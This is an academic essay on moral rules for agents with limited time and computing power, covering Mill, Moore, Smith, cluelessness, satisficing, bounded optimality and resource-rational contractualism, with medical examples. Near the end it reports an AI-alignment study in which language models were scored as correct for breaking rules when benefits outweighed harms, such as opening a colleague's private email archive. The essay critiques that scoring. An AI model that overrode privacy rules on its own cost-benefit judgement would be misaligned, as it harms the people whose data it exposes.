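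An epistemic "can" also varies from person to person. Suppose a neighbour has a computer fast enough to predict that Doug will steal the car, while Doug's sister doesn't know what he will do. On Pereboom's account, his sister can appropriately recommend that he leave the car alone, but the neighbour can't. That difference makes sense for recommendations, because the neighbour knows that this one won't work. But it would make no sense for Doug's obligation to depend on who is speaking.

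For a compatibilist, on the other hand, Doug's obligation doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. He can leave the car alone, in the weak sense, as long as he would do so if he chose to, however easy he is to predict. So the difficulty of computing the future doesn't make "ought" statements true on either view, though it helps to explain why it is reasonable for people to deliberate, give advice and try.

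Limited computing power can even take obligations away. Haji's account of ability excludes things that a person could do only by a fluke, such as a novice's hole in one at golf. Suppose the doctor with 60 treatments has no feasible method for finding the best combination. She is physically able to prescribe it, but only by luck, so on Haji's account she lacks the ability that obligation requires. This would be so whether or not determinism is true, and Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis is about this kind of limit. The doctor may still be obliged to choose as well as she can in the time she has.

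## How can a rule guide someone who cannot compute what justifies it?

A doctor who can't work out which combination of 60 treatments is best will probably follow a published guideline. If good results justify the guideline, she is relying on a calculation she can't do herself, which is harmless as long as somebody else has done it. Everyone who follows a moral rule such as "keep your promises" is in her position, but it is less clear that anybody has done the calculation.

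### Mill's almanac

John Stuart Mill was both a determinist and a utilitarian, who held that acts are right to the extent that they promote happiness. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he answers critics who said that nobody has time before acting to calculate an act's effects on the general happiness. Mill replies that, by the same reasoning, Christianity couldn't guide anyone, because there isn't time to read through the Old and New Testaments before every act. He adds that people have been learning what acts tend to do throughout human history, so nobody has to work it all out anew. Sailors, similarly, take the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables, to sea "ready calculated", so they don't have to work out the positions of the stars there.

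Mill calls rules such as those against theft and lying secondary principles. In his view, we need to appeal directly to the general happiness only when these principles conflict. Suppose the nurse has promised a colleague not to mention the colleague's mistake, but honesty requires her to tell the patient. She then has to ask whether keeping the promise or being honest matters more to people's happiness. Mill also thinks we can keep improving the rules indefinitely as we learn more about their effects.

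The comparison with the almanac answers the complaint about time, but it does less to show that we should trust moral rules. Astronomers calculate the almanac's tables from a well-tested theory, and a navigator soon notices if they give the wrong position. Nobody calculated moral rules this way, and some bad ones, such as those that put wives under their husbands' control, lasted for centuries. Experience can correct a rule only if people can see its bad effects and trace them to the rule.

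### Moore on exceptions

G. E. Moore was more doubtful about how much experience can teach us. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he defines a duty as the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. To identify it, we would have to know every effect of every alternative for the rest of time. He concludes that we never have any reason to think an act is our duty. At best, we can find out which of a few likely alternatives generally has better results in the near future.

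Moore thought we could do this for a few rules, such as those against murder and theft. Most people want to stay alive and to own things, and if murder and theft were common, they would waste time protecting themselves that they could put to better use. Moore admitted that breaking such a rule is sometimes best, but argued that nobody should ever do so if the rule is both generally useful and generally practised:

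1. Following the rule has better results than breaking it in a large majority of cases.
2. So in any particular case, following it is probably better.
3. Someone who believes that her case is an exception knows little about the effects of her act, and is probably biased by wanting something she would gain by breaking the rule.
4. So the rule is more reliable than her judgement, and she should follow it.

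Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 cases are real exceptions to the rule. An agent recognises 40 of them, but also mistakes 95 of the 950 ordinary cases for exceptions. Of the 135 cases she considers exceptions, only about 30% are. If the stakes are the same in every case, she would do better never to break the rule, even though she judges most exceptions and most ordinary cases correctly.

But if she mistook only 10 ordinary cases for exceptions, she would be right 40 times out of 50 and should trust her judgement. Even with 95 mistakes, if breaking the rule in a real exception does more than 2.4 times as much good as breaking it in an ordinary case does harm, she should break it whenever she thinks she has found an exception. Moore's argument therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of the rule, but doesn't show that we should never break it.

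Mill handles this point better when he discusses lying. He allows a lie when nothing else would save someone from great and undeserved harm, for example when a criminal asks for information. But he wants people to recognise such exceptions openly and, if possible, define their limits. Someone who knows the exceptions in advance depends less on her judgement when she is tempted.

Moore also worried that justified exceptions would encourage unjustified ones, because other people would notice only that somebody had broken the rule. He therefore thought it right to punish a person for breaking a useful rule even if breaking it was right in that case.

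### Criteria and procedures

If we can be right to punish someone for acting rightly, what makes an act right must be different from what we should tell people to do. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales made this distinction explicit in 1971. A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can apply it when deciding. A decision procedure is a method that an agent follows to choose. Bales argued that if people can't calculate the consequences of their acts in time, utilitarianism is a poor decision procedure but could still be the correct criterion of rightness.

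Investors know this difference. The best investment is the one that will earn the most, but "buy whatever will earn the most" is useless advice. Someone who puts the same amount into a cheap index fund every month will probably earn more than someone who tries to pick the best investments.

Peter Railton used the distinction in 1984 to answer the complaint that people who are always calculating how to do the most good would make cold friends and partners. He describes Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she is feeling low, although the fare might do more good if given to charity. The trip may be wrong by a consequentialist criterion, on which only results make acts right. But it may be best for Juan to be the kind of person who makes it, because people who love others in this way may do more good over their lives than people who calculate. Railton adds that such a person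 would change how he lived if he came to think it morally indefensible. The criterion can therefore guide him even if he rarely thinks about it.

A criterion can guide people who cannot apply it themselves by helping someone choose the procedures they follow. A hospital that wants fewer patients to die can compare the death rates under two reporting rules, then tell its nurses to follow the better one. The nurses don't have to calculate anything, but somebody has to be able to apply the criterion at least roughly, or the hospital could not tell which rule was better.

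### Must a moral theory be usable?

Holly Smith, in *Making Morality Work* (2018), examines the demand that people be able to use a moral theory to make decisions. Graham (2019), in a review also called *Making Morality Work*, lists the reasons Smith finds for this demand. Some philosophers think being usable is part of what we mean by morality. Others think it would be unfair if some people couldn't live a moral life because they lacked information. People may also need a usable theory if morality is to improve society, or if they are to act as the theory recommends.

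Smith distinguishes two kinds of usability. Roughly, an agent can use a principle in the *core* sense if she believes that some act open to her has the feature the principle requires and, if she wanted to follow the principle, would conclude from this that she should do the act. The *extended* sense also requires her beliefs about the act to be true. Suppose a nurse misreads a chart, thinks she gave the wrong dose, and decides to report it because of the rule "report every dosing error". She has used the rule in the core sense, but not in the extended sense, because there was no error.

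Smith argues that no plausible theory can be usable by everyone in the extended sense, since anyone can have false beliefs. It is enough that the theory excuses people for mistakes they couldn't help. Uncertainty is a different problem. Smith's definition requires full belief, so a nurse who is only 70% sure that the dose was wrong can't use the rule directly even in the core sense.

*Moral Decision Guides* (Smith 2022) discusses the standard example, in which Dr Jill's patient has a minor skin complaint. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which. Drug B would certainly relieve the complaint without curing it.

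| Treatment | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jill should prescribe B even though she knows it isn't the best treatment, so "do whatever has the best results" can't be her decision procedure. She needs a further rule for handling risk, such as "maximise expected value".

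Smith's solution pairs a governing theory, which states what makes acts right, with a ranked list of decision guides for people who can't apply it directly. The governing theory itself is at the top of the list. The next guide tells people to maximise the expected value of their acts by the theory's standards. For people who can't estimate that, there are simpler guides, and the last one permits every option. An agent should follow the highest guide she can use. She uses the governing theory indirectly, provided she follows the guide because she believes it suits that theory. This condition matters because people can follow the same guide for different reasons. A mayor who copies her predecessor's budget cuts may be trying to serve the city, or just to win re-election.

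An agent may also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith adds a list of precepts for ranking them, then maxims for ranking the precepts, and so on. Graham doubts that this will help many people, because someone who is unsure what to do is likely to be even less sure about such abstract questions. In *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism* (2021), Clarke-Doane quotes Smith's admission that some agents may be uncertain at every level.

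Graham would rather accept that the true theory may be hard to use. He also thinks Smith's definition of usability is too strict. Suppose pressing a button has a 50% chance of doing some good and otherwise does nothing. Someone who believes she should do whatever has the best results can decide to press it on that basis, even though she isn't sure that pressing it will help. This seems right, but the example is easy because pressing the button can't make things worse. Jill has to weigh a cure against a death, and she can't work out from the criterion alone how much risk to take. She can use it to judge how good or bad each outcome would be, which she needs to know before she can use any sensible rule about risk.

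Clarke-Doane argues that no theory is usable by everyone in the sense that matters most, because someone could know everything about what she ought to do and still wonder whether to do it. This may be true, but Smith is trying to solve a different problem, that of people who already want to follow their moral theory but don't know how.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Smith's solution and the hospital's comparison both depend on the assumption that we can learn something about which acts have good results, which James Lenman challenged in 2000. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's example of Richard, a bandit in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard spares a pregnant woman, Angie, on a compassionate whim. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, Hitler's crimes were among the consequences of Richard's mercy.

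Ordinary acts can have equally large effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay will probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is born, who does different things and has different descendants. These differences are likely to matter far more than one safe crossing.

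If an act's actual results make it right, we seem to have no idea which acts are right. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Lenman's paper (2009) give one version of this argument. On such a theory, we can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because we don't know its distant effects. But we can tell that he acted wrongly, so the theory is false.

Moore suggested that the effects of an act fade over time. Greaves rejects this, because the number of people whose existence depends on an act is likely to grow. We also can't assume that the good and bad effects will balance out. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 1 unit, and that it also has a million later effects, each independently and equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. These effects will typically add up to hundreds of units above or below zero, so the probability that helping turns out for the best is only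 about 50.04%.

Shiller argues that the effects of our acts do fade if many events are truly random. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a pack and then shuffle it in a truly random way, the card's starting place doesn't affect the odds of drawing it. A determinist can't give this reply, because in a determined world the starting place helps to fix where the card ends up, however thorough the shuffle.

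Greaves assumes determinism for simplicity, but the reply works with or without it: we should judge acts by their expected value, given what the agent knows. Each of the million differences has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0, so helping the old lady still has an expected value of 1. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. As with the patient's chances of recovery, it doesn't matter that the past has already settled which story is true. As the MIT notes point out, a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, so the 50.04% chance needn't discourage us.

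Lenman objects that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no more reason to expect one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know nothing about a book's colour, you might give "red" a probability of ½, because the book is either red or not red. But you might also list ten possible colours and give "red" 1/10. Greaves answers that we need to restrict the principle rather than abandon it, since we also rely on something like it when we interpret medical trials. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), agrees that practical reasoning can't do without it, although she thinks we can't defend it independently.

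Lenman also asks what could justify expected value as a decision procedure. If the answer is that using it will actually produce the best results, we are just as clueless about whether that is true. The MIT notes suggest that expected value could instead be part of the criterion of rightness, so that an act is right if it is best given the agent's evidence. This view avoids Lenman's question and implies that Hitler acted wrongly whatever happens in the next thousand years, but it gives up the idea that actual results make acts right.

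Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, keeps this idea and argues that cluelessness is no worse for consequentialism than scepticism is for the belief that there is a world independent of our minds. We may be unable to refute the sceptic, but this doesn't show that there is no such world. This is a good defence of the criterion, but it gives the nurse no reason to trust her hospital's rule.

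### When the effects don't cancel

The reply from expected value works only if the possibilities are symmetrical. Greaves uses the term *complex cluelessness* for cases where they aren't, and where we have some reason to think the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be better, some reason to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

Greaves's main example is donating to a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But preventing these deaths also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical.

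Suppose that saving a child is worth 1 unit, and that the effects on population will be worth either +3 or −3. If the probability of +3 is *p*, the expected value of saving the child is 1 + 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2. When *p* is ½, this is 1, as if the population effects had cancelled out. But if the evidence is consistent with any value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.7, the expected value could be anything from −0.8 to 2.2.

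Greaves considers several rules for someone in this position. A lenient rule permits an act unless some alternative is better for every reasonable value of *p*, so it permits both giving and not giving and doesn't help her choose. A strict rule permits an act only if no alternative is better for any reasonable value of *p*, so it forbids both and she can't follow it. She could settle on one value of *p*, and Greaves admits that this may be the correct response, but an equally reasonable person could settle on another value and reach the opposite conclusion.

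This is also a problem for rules. A hospital's reporting rule saves lives, so it too affects the population, and a rule that thousands of nurses follow has larger systematic effects than a single act. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) is more hopeful and argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. We can compare hospitals over ten years, but to check a rule's effects over a thousand years in the same way, we would need many histories with the rule and many without it, and we have only one. A consequentialist who trusts the rule has to assume, as Moore did, that its distant effects don't generally reverse its visible benefits.

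### Duties that don't rest on results

Other philosophers think the nurse doesn't need this assumption. W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, including to keep promises, make up for harm we have done, and help others. He thought we can recognize these duties by reflection, without first checking their effects. A lecture in the Gifford Archives describes the general view that such duties are binding unless they conflict with more urgent ones. On this view, the nurse ought to tell her patient about the wrong dose because she has harmed him or put him at risk, and because he trusted her with his care. She already knows these facts, so she can grasp the reason for the rule as easily as the rule itself.

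Moore denied that rules of conduct could be self-evident. If "do not murder" means that murder always has worse results than the alternatives, we need evidence for it. But this objection depends on Moore's definition of duty as whatever causes the most good, which Ross rejected. Mill raised a stronger objection, that when two duties conflict, a utilitarian can at least try to compare their effects on happiness, whereas someone with several independent duties has no common standard. Ross accepted that there is no common standard and thought we have to judge each case. Our inability to predict consequences makes this lack less of a disadvantage, since Mill's standard may not give an answer either.

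These duties don't avoid the problem completely either. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, and Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, also expects the problem to spread to other theories. A strict duty not to cause harm might seem to forbid driving to the shops, because the trip will change who is born, and some of those people will kill others.

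A defender of such duties can reply that the driver doesn't cause these deaths in the relevant sense. The MIT notes observe that we often treat a chain of causes as broken when somebody else acts voluntarily. This is a reasonable limit on a duty not to harm, but not on a duty to help, because people need famine relief just as much if a corrupt government caused the famine. So the nurse can know that she owes her patient the truth without knowing who will be born in 300 years. But when she decides whether to give part of her salary to buy bednets, Ross's duty to help others leaves her as uncertain about population as everyone else.

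## Which rules suit an agent with limited time and computing power?

A nurse can take weeks to decide how much of her salary to give away, but she has to decide right away how to treat someone who is bleeding. A rule that leads to excellent choices may still be a bad one for emergencies if it takes too long to apply. To compare rules, we need to consider how much time and computing power they take to use, as well as their results.

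### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for rational choice under limits of time, information and computing power. He thought that people often set a standard, which he called an aspiration level, and take the first option that meets it instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles. Every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the other five.

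How well this works depends on the standard. Suppose that each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and that looking at one uses resources worth 2. If the best option so far is worth *s*, the probability that the next one is better is (100 − *s*)/100, and if it is better, it is better by (100 − *s*)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore (100 − *s*)²/200, which equals 2 when *s* is 80. So she should take the first option worth at least 80. On average she will look at five options, use resources worth 10 and get something worth 90, which leaves her with 80. If she looked at 20 options and took the best, she would get about 95 but use resources worth 40. If each look used resources worth 8, she should lower her standard to 60.

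Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable standard is the best strategy for certain problems in which gathering information uses up resources. But to set the standard in this example, the agent has to know how good the options tend to be. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian also object that Simon's work didn't lead to a general account of how limited agents should think, because it considered only one design for an agent.

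### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is bounded optimality, which they illustrate with chess. A perfectly rational player would find the best move instantly, which no computer can do. A program that searched the game to the end would find the best move eventually, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its hardware can run would do better, on average, in the situations it may face. Formally, its program *l* has the highest V(*l*, *M*, *E*) of all the programs that machine *M* can run, where V is the average value a program achieves on *M* in a set of environments *E*. This definition accounts for speed, since a program that computes for too long gets worse results.

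There is always a program that meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs, and at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian don't know which. Bounded optimality can therefore be used to judge procedures, but nobody can follow it as a procedure.

Some simple tasks have an identifiable best program. Suppose a machine has several procedures for making a decision, each with a known quality *q* and a known running time *t*. With a fixed deadline, the machine should use the best procedure that finishes in time. If the decision loses *c* in value for every minute it takes, the machine should use the procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*.

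Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to human minds, under the name resource rationality. A person's best procedure is the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting choice − expected cost of the thinking.

An agent who thinks through a decision gives up whatever else she could have done with the same time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths weigh this loss against the benefits of thinking. They present this mainly as a method for building psychological models, rather than as a new standard for judging people. But it is also a reasonable standard, because someone who cares about results has good reason to care about what she gives up in order to think.

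### A medic with twelve patients

Suppose a medic has 12 patients and can treat only one at a time. There are 12 × 11 × … × 1 = 479,001,600 possible orders, and considering one every second would take about 15 years. But she may not have to consider them all. Suppose each patient has an urgency score, which measures the harm done by each minute of waiting, and she wants to minimise the total harm. She can divide each patient's urgency by the treatment time, then treat the patients in order from the highest result to the lowest. Here is an example with three patients:

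| Patient | Treatment time (minutes) | Urgency | Urgency ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 30 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Cal | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |

If she treats Cal, then Ben, then Ana, Ben waits 5 minutes and Ana waits 35, so the total harm is 9 × 5 + 2 × 35 = 115. Treating the most urgent patient first (Ben, Cal, Ana) gives 160, and taking the shortest treatments first (Cal, Ana, Ben) gives 145.

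This method always finds the best order. Suppose any two patients are next to each other in the queue. The first has urgency *u* and takes *a* minutes, and the second has urgency *v* and takes *b* minutes. If the medic swaps them, the first waits *b* minutes longer, which adds *ub* to the harm, and the second waits *a* minutes less, which subtracts *va*. Nobody else's wait changes, so the swap reduces the total harm exactly when *va* > *ub*, which is the same as *v*/*b* > *u*/*a*. Any order that doesn't follow the ratios contains an adjacent pair worth swapping, so it can't be the best.

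For 12 patients, this takes 12 divisions and at most 66 comparisons. So a problem can be tractable even when it has a huge number of options.

Deadlines make the problem harder. Suppose treatment helps a patient only if the medic finishes it by a certain time, and she wants to maximize the total urgency of the patients she treats in time. If Ben's deadline is 30 minutes and the others have an hour, sorting by ratio puts Cal first, and the medic finishes treating Ben five minutes too late. If she started with Ben, she would treat all three in time.

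Sorting by ratio is only a rule of thumb for this version, which is NP-hard in general because it includes subset sum as a special case. If all the patients have the same deadline and each one's urgency equals the treatment time, a medic who finds the best plan also finds out whether some of the treatment times add up to exactly the time available.

Even so, a laptop could solve the problem for just 12 patients almost instantly. If a set of patients can all be saved, treating them in order of deadline will save them, so the laptop only has to compare the 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets. Comparing them by hand would take her far too long.

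We can use the resource-rational formula to compare sorting with searching for the best plan. Suppose, for illustration, that sorting takes a minute and leads to a plan worth 80 on average. Searching leads to a plan worth 100, but takes 15 minutes on paper with a few shortcuts, or 2 minutes with a laptop, including typing.

| Situation | Sorting | Searching |
|---|---|---|
| On paper, each minute costs 2 | 80 − 2 = 78 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
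| On paper, each minute costs 0.5 | 80 − 0.5 = 79.5 | 100 − 7.5 = 92.5 |
| With a laptop, each minute costs 2 | 80 − 2 = 78 | 100 − 4 = 96 |

Working on paper, she should search only if a minute's delay does less than about 1.4 units of harm. So the right procedure depends on her equipment and on how quickly her patients are getting worse.

She may also not know how long she has. Russell and Subramanian consider agents who may have to stop thinking at any moment and act on the best answer so far. Suppose the medic is equally likely to have to start work at any time in the next 20 minutes, and that delay doesn't reduce a plan's value. If she only searches on paper, she has a plan in time in a quarter of cases, so searching is worth 25. Sorting alone is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76. If she sorts first and then searches, she has the sorted plan in 75% of cases and the best plan in 20%, which is worth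 60 + 20 = 80.

### When simple rules are more accurate

In the medic's case, sorting is less accurate than searching, and is sometimes better only because it is quicker. In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-author Henry Brighton (2009) go further and argue that using less information, computation and time can make people *more* accurate. If so, a simple rule can be better even for an agent with unlimited time and computing power.

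For example, suppose a hospital wants to estimate the risk of a complication on two wards, where the true risks are 10% and 14%. It could estimate each ward's risk from that ward's own records, or it could ignore the difference between the wards and make one estimate from their combined records. The table shows the typical error of each method in percentage points.

| Patients on each ward | Separate estimates | One combined estimate |
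|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

With only 20 patients on each ward, the wards' records differ mostly by chance, and the more detailed method counts these differences as real. Statisticians call this overfitting. With 500 patients, the detailed method is better.

Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, distinguish risk, where we know all the options, consequences and probabilities, from uncertainty, where we don't. They recommend probability theory for risk and, for uncertainty, simple rules that are robust rather than optimal. They think most of the important problems people face involve uncertainty. *Embodied Heuristics* adds that Simon never meant bounded rationality to be a kind of optimisation under constraints, which is how Lieder and Griffiths treat it.

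The two approaches often agree in practice. With 20 patients on each ward, the combined estimate takes less computation and is more accurate, so it also scores higher on the resource-rational formula. Lieder and Griffiths also give a version of the formula for agents who know only part of how their environment works, but it still requires probabilities for what the agent doesn't know. An agent who can't list what might go wrong has no good way to calculate an expected value, and a rule's record in similar cases may be the best guide she has. Some simple rules have good records. *More Thumbs Than Rules* mentions evidence that some predict heart attacks about as well as slower, more complex medical procedures.

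### Moral rules as ready-made agreements

To apply the resource-rational formula to moral choices, we need to define what makes a result good, because the formula doesn't. A utilitarian could use total happiness. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, start instead from contractualism, the view that people should act in ways they would all agree to if they could bargain under ideal conditions. Their theory mainly describes how people actually make moral judgements.

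The ideal agreement is often identified with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains. Suppose two people must share ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. If the first person gets *x* tokens, the product of their gains is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is greatest when each gets five.

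Nobody has time to negotiate everything, so people take shortcuts. One is to imagine the negotiation, as a doctor does when she treats an unconscious patient on the assumption that he would consent. Another is to agree on a rule that covers many cases. Levine and colleagues argue that a rule is useful if the benefit of applying it often and with little effort outweighs the harm from its mistakes. A rule can be too narrow, like "Don't steal from the woman in the floral dress in this café today", which is never wrong but won't be needed again, or too broad, like "Don't do anything", which always applies but is wrong whenever action is needed.

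When mistakes would do more harm but thinking takes no more time or effort, people should think harder. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, tested this with two moral dilemmas. The higher the stakes, the more people used an effortful method instead of following a general rule. The evidence for language models was mixed. But *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that limits on computing power don't by themselves determine which moral process people use.

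Other problems come from contractualism itself. Harry Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory can't easily explain many ordinary judgements about animals and future people. Levine and colleagues admit that bargaining favours people who can more easily walk away. If a desperate worker accepts terrible pay because the alternative is worse, both sides gain, yet many people think the arrangement is wrong. A rule can therefore be an efficient substitute for an unfair bargain, which is a limitation for a psychological theory but a more serious problem for anyone using the theory to decide what people ought to do.

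In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should choose whichever decision method maximises the expected product of people's gains, minus a penalty for the resources that method uses. To illustrate this, they gave four language models 240 stories in which breaking a rule would bring some benefit. In the 120 "hard" stories, breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. In the 120 "easy" ones, it would do more harm and bring a small benefit to only one party.

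The researchers prompted the models in four ways: to answer without explanation, to apply familiar rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation according to the stakes and how unusual the case was. They measured effort by how much text the models produced. All four methods did almost perfectly on the easy stories. Applying rules took little text but often gave the "wrong" answer on the hard ones. Simulating a negotiation was nearly perfect on both but took the most text. Letting the model choose fell between these two, and helped the smallest model most.

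These results show that a prompt can make a model spend more effort on some cases than others. They are much weaker evidence about whether its answers were morally right, because the researchers decided in advance that the correct answer was whatever would benefit everyone. By that standard, breaking the rule was always correct in the hard stories, including one about opening a colleague's private email archive to rescue a project that would also benefit her. In the prompt for simulated negotiation, the researchers told the model to assume that its answer wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. That assumption removes one of Moore's main reasons for keeping useful rules, that exceptions encourage other exceptions.

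### How many people, and how far ahead?

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes another choice that limited agents face, between considering more people and relationships (breadth) and tracing consequences further into the future (depth). In the paper's model, considering *b* people and relationships for *H* steps takes α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ units of resources, where α, β and *p* are constants. If all three constants are 1 and an agent has 60 units, she can consider 5 people and relationships for 11 steps, or 20 for only 2.

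In one example, a social network has five people: two extremists, two moderates, and someone who connects them. A moderator can punish only the extremists, or the connector as well. Each option is scored by how polarised the group becomes, and scores closer to zero are better. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, punishing all three seems better, scoring −0.09 against −0.30 for punishing only the extremists. But resentment builds up, and in the long run punishing all three scores −0.96, against −0.63 for punishing only the extremists.

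Kanwal and colleagues suggest that ethical theories are strategies for acting under different limits. In comparisons they call "deliberately schematic", utilitarians consider many people, contractualists think hard about a few, and virtuous people act from trained habits without looking ahead. Their model defines the true value of an act as the welfare it produces over time, so rules and virtues can only be shortcuts to good results. Ross, who thought that promises matter in themselves, would reject that definition. The model is more useful to someone who accepts the definition and wants to know how to divide her attention.

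### Timing three moral programs

Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, measured how much computation a stored rule can save. They created a simple world of ten situations, each offering several actions. Every action had a fixed value, chosen at random between −40 and +40, which the programs could learn only by trying it. Three programs each made 300 decisions:

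| Program | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Try every action, then compare all the recorded values at each decision | Reached the best values |
| Satisficing | Repeat an action once it has turned out to have a positive value | Reached acceptable values, much faster |
| Rule-storing | Search like the thorough program, then save the best action as a rule for that situation | Reached the best values at a twentieth of the thorough program's cost |

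The researchers measured computation in program steps, not seconds. They describe the third program as a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology, the view that acts are right if they conform to moral duties. But its rules are just stored results of comparing outcomes. The experiment therefore shows how much computation an agent can avoid by not repeating a search, not that an ethics of duty takes less computation than an ethics of outcomes.

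Rules also work unusually well in this simple world because the same situations keep coming back and the values never change. If the values changed, the third program would go on following its old rules, because it never rechecks a saved rule. The program can also safely try every action, whereas a medic can't safely test every drug on her patients.

### Choosing how to choose

The comparison between sorting and searching assumed that the medic knew how good each method's plan would be. But she might have to do the search to find that out. She could first decide whether estimating the value of searching is worth the time, but that decision would take time too, so she might need to decide whether to make it. If she has to use an already chosen procedure to choose every procedure, she can never begin. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of computations for a decision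 is often harder than the decision itself.

They avoid this regress by evaluating whole programs instead of the thinking behind each decision. A designer can compare programs once, and the agent can then use the best one many times. Suppose a hospital spends 100 hours comparing two ways of ordering patients, and the better one saves a minute per patient. The hospital recovers that time after 6,000 patients, but it would be absurd to make the comparison while 12 people were waiting.

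People don't have designers, but Lieder and Griffiths think that we usually have a good procedure before we need one, through evolution, learning and childhood development. When several procedures are available, we may choose between them with simple rules that Lieder and Griffiths call "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

So the regress ends with a procedure that the agent uses without having chosen it. This isn't irrational. A child doesn't choose how to learn before she starts learning, and she can use what she learns to improve her methods later. This reply explains how an agent can get started, but it doesn't show that her first procedures are good.

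### Is it too hard to find good rules?

Gigerenzer describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules suited to different environments. One kind of rule is a fast and frugal tree, a series of questions that ends as soon as an answer determines what to do. For example, a medic might first ask whether a patient is breathing, and treat him immediately if he isn't. Each tree is easy to use, but something has to build a good collection of trees and a way to choose among them.

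*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) argues that this is intractable, because a process of adaptation would need astronomical computing resources to guarantee toolboxes that meet even a minimal standard. The medic's example shows that the number of possible toolboxes alone wouldn't establish this, but the paper gives a mathematical proof, building on earlier work by Otworowska and colleagues. The result holds even if a good toolbox exists for the environment in question. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument about resource rationality in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, where they say that appealing to evolution just moves the intractability from the individual to evolution.

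Even in four billion years, evolution could not have tested every possible design. At a trillion designs per second, it would have tested about 1.3 × 10²⁹, which is enough to cover every combination of 96 yes-or-no features, but not of 97.

A better reply is that evolution can keep small improvements without searching every combination, which may work well in many environments even if it fails in some. The proofs don't rule that out, but a defender who gives this reply can no longer argue that a rule must be good because it evolved. Lieder and Griffiths agree that we shouldn't expect people's rules to be perfect, and cite evidence that people collect *too much* information before making simple judgements about what they see. Evolution also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what a contractualist or a utilitarian wants.

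Learning and inherited practice give us better reasons to trust some rules. Finding the best of all possible rules may be intractable, but comparing a few known ones usually isn't. A hospital with five rules for the order in which it treats patients could try each on 200 patients and keep the one with the best results. This would give it evidence about those five rules, though not about whether a sixth would be better, and the results could be misleading if the groups of patients differed. Levine and colleagues point out that each generation learns many of its rules from the last, so inherited practice supplies rules to test. A rule's survival is weaker evidence for it than a test, particularly if the people it harms have never had much power to change it.

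If "ought" implies "can", the medic, like the doctor with 60 treatments, is obliged only to do as well as she feasibly can. That includes replacing her rule if a better one becomes available. Her hospital has more time than she does, so we can reasonably expect it to test the rule before the next emergency.

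## Do "importance" and "relevance" keep a meaning if everything is determined?

A hospital that tests two rules for treating patients assumes that it is important which rule it adopts, and that the patients' survival rates are relevant to the choice. If determinism is true, both assumptions can seem mistaken. One might think that being important means making a difference to what happens, and that being relevant means bearing on a question that could go either way. But if the past has fixed which rule the hospital will adopt and which patients will live, nothing could go either way, so it seems that nothing is important or relevant.

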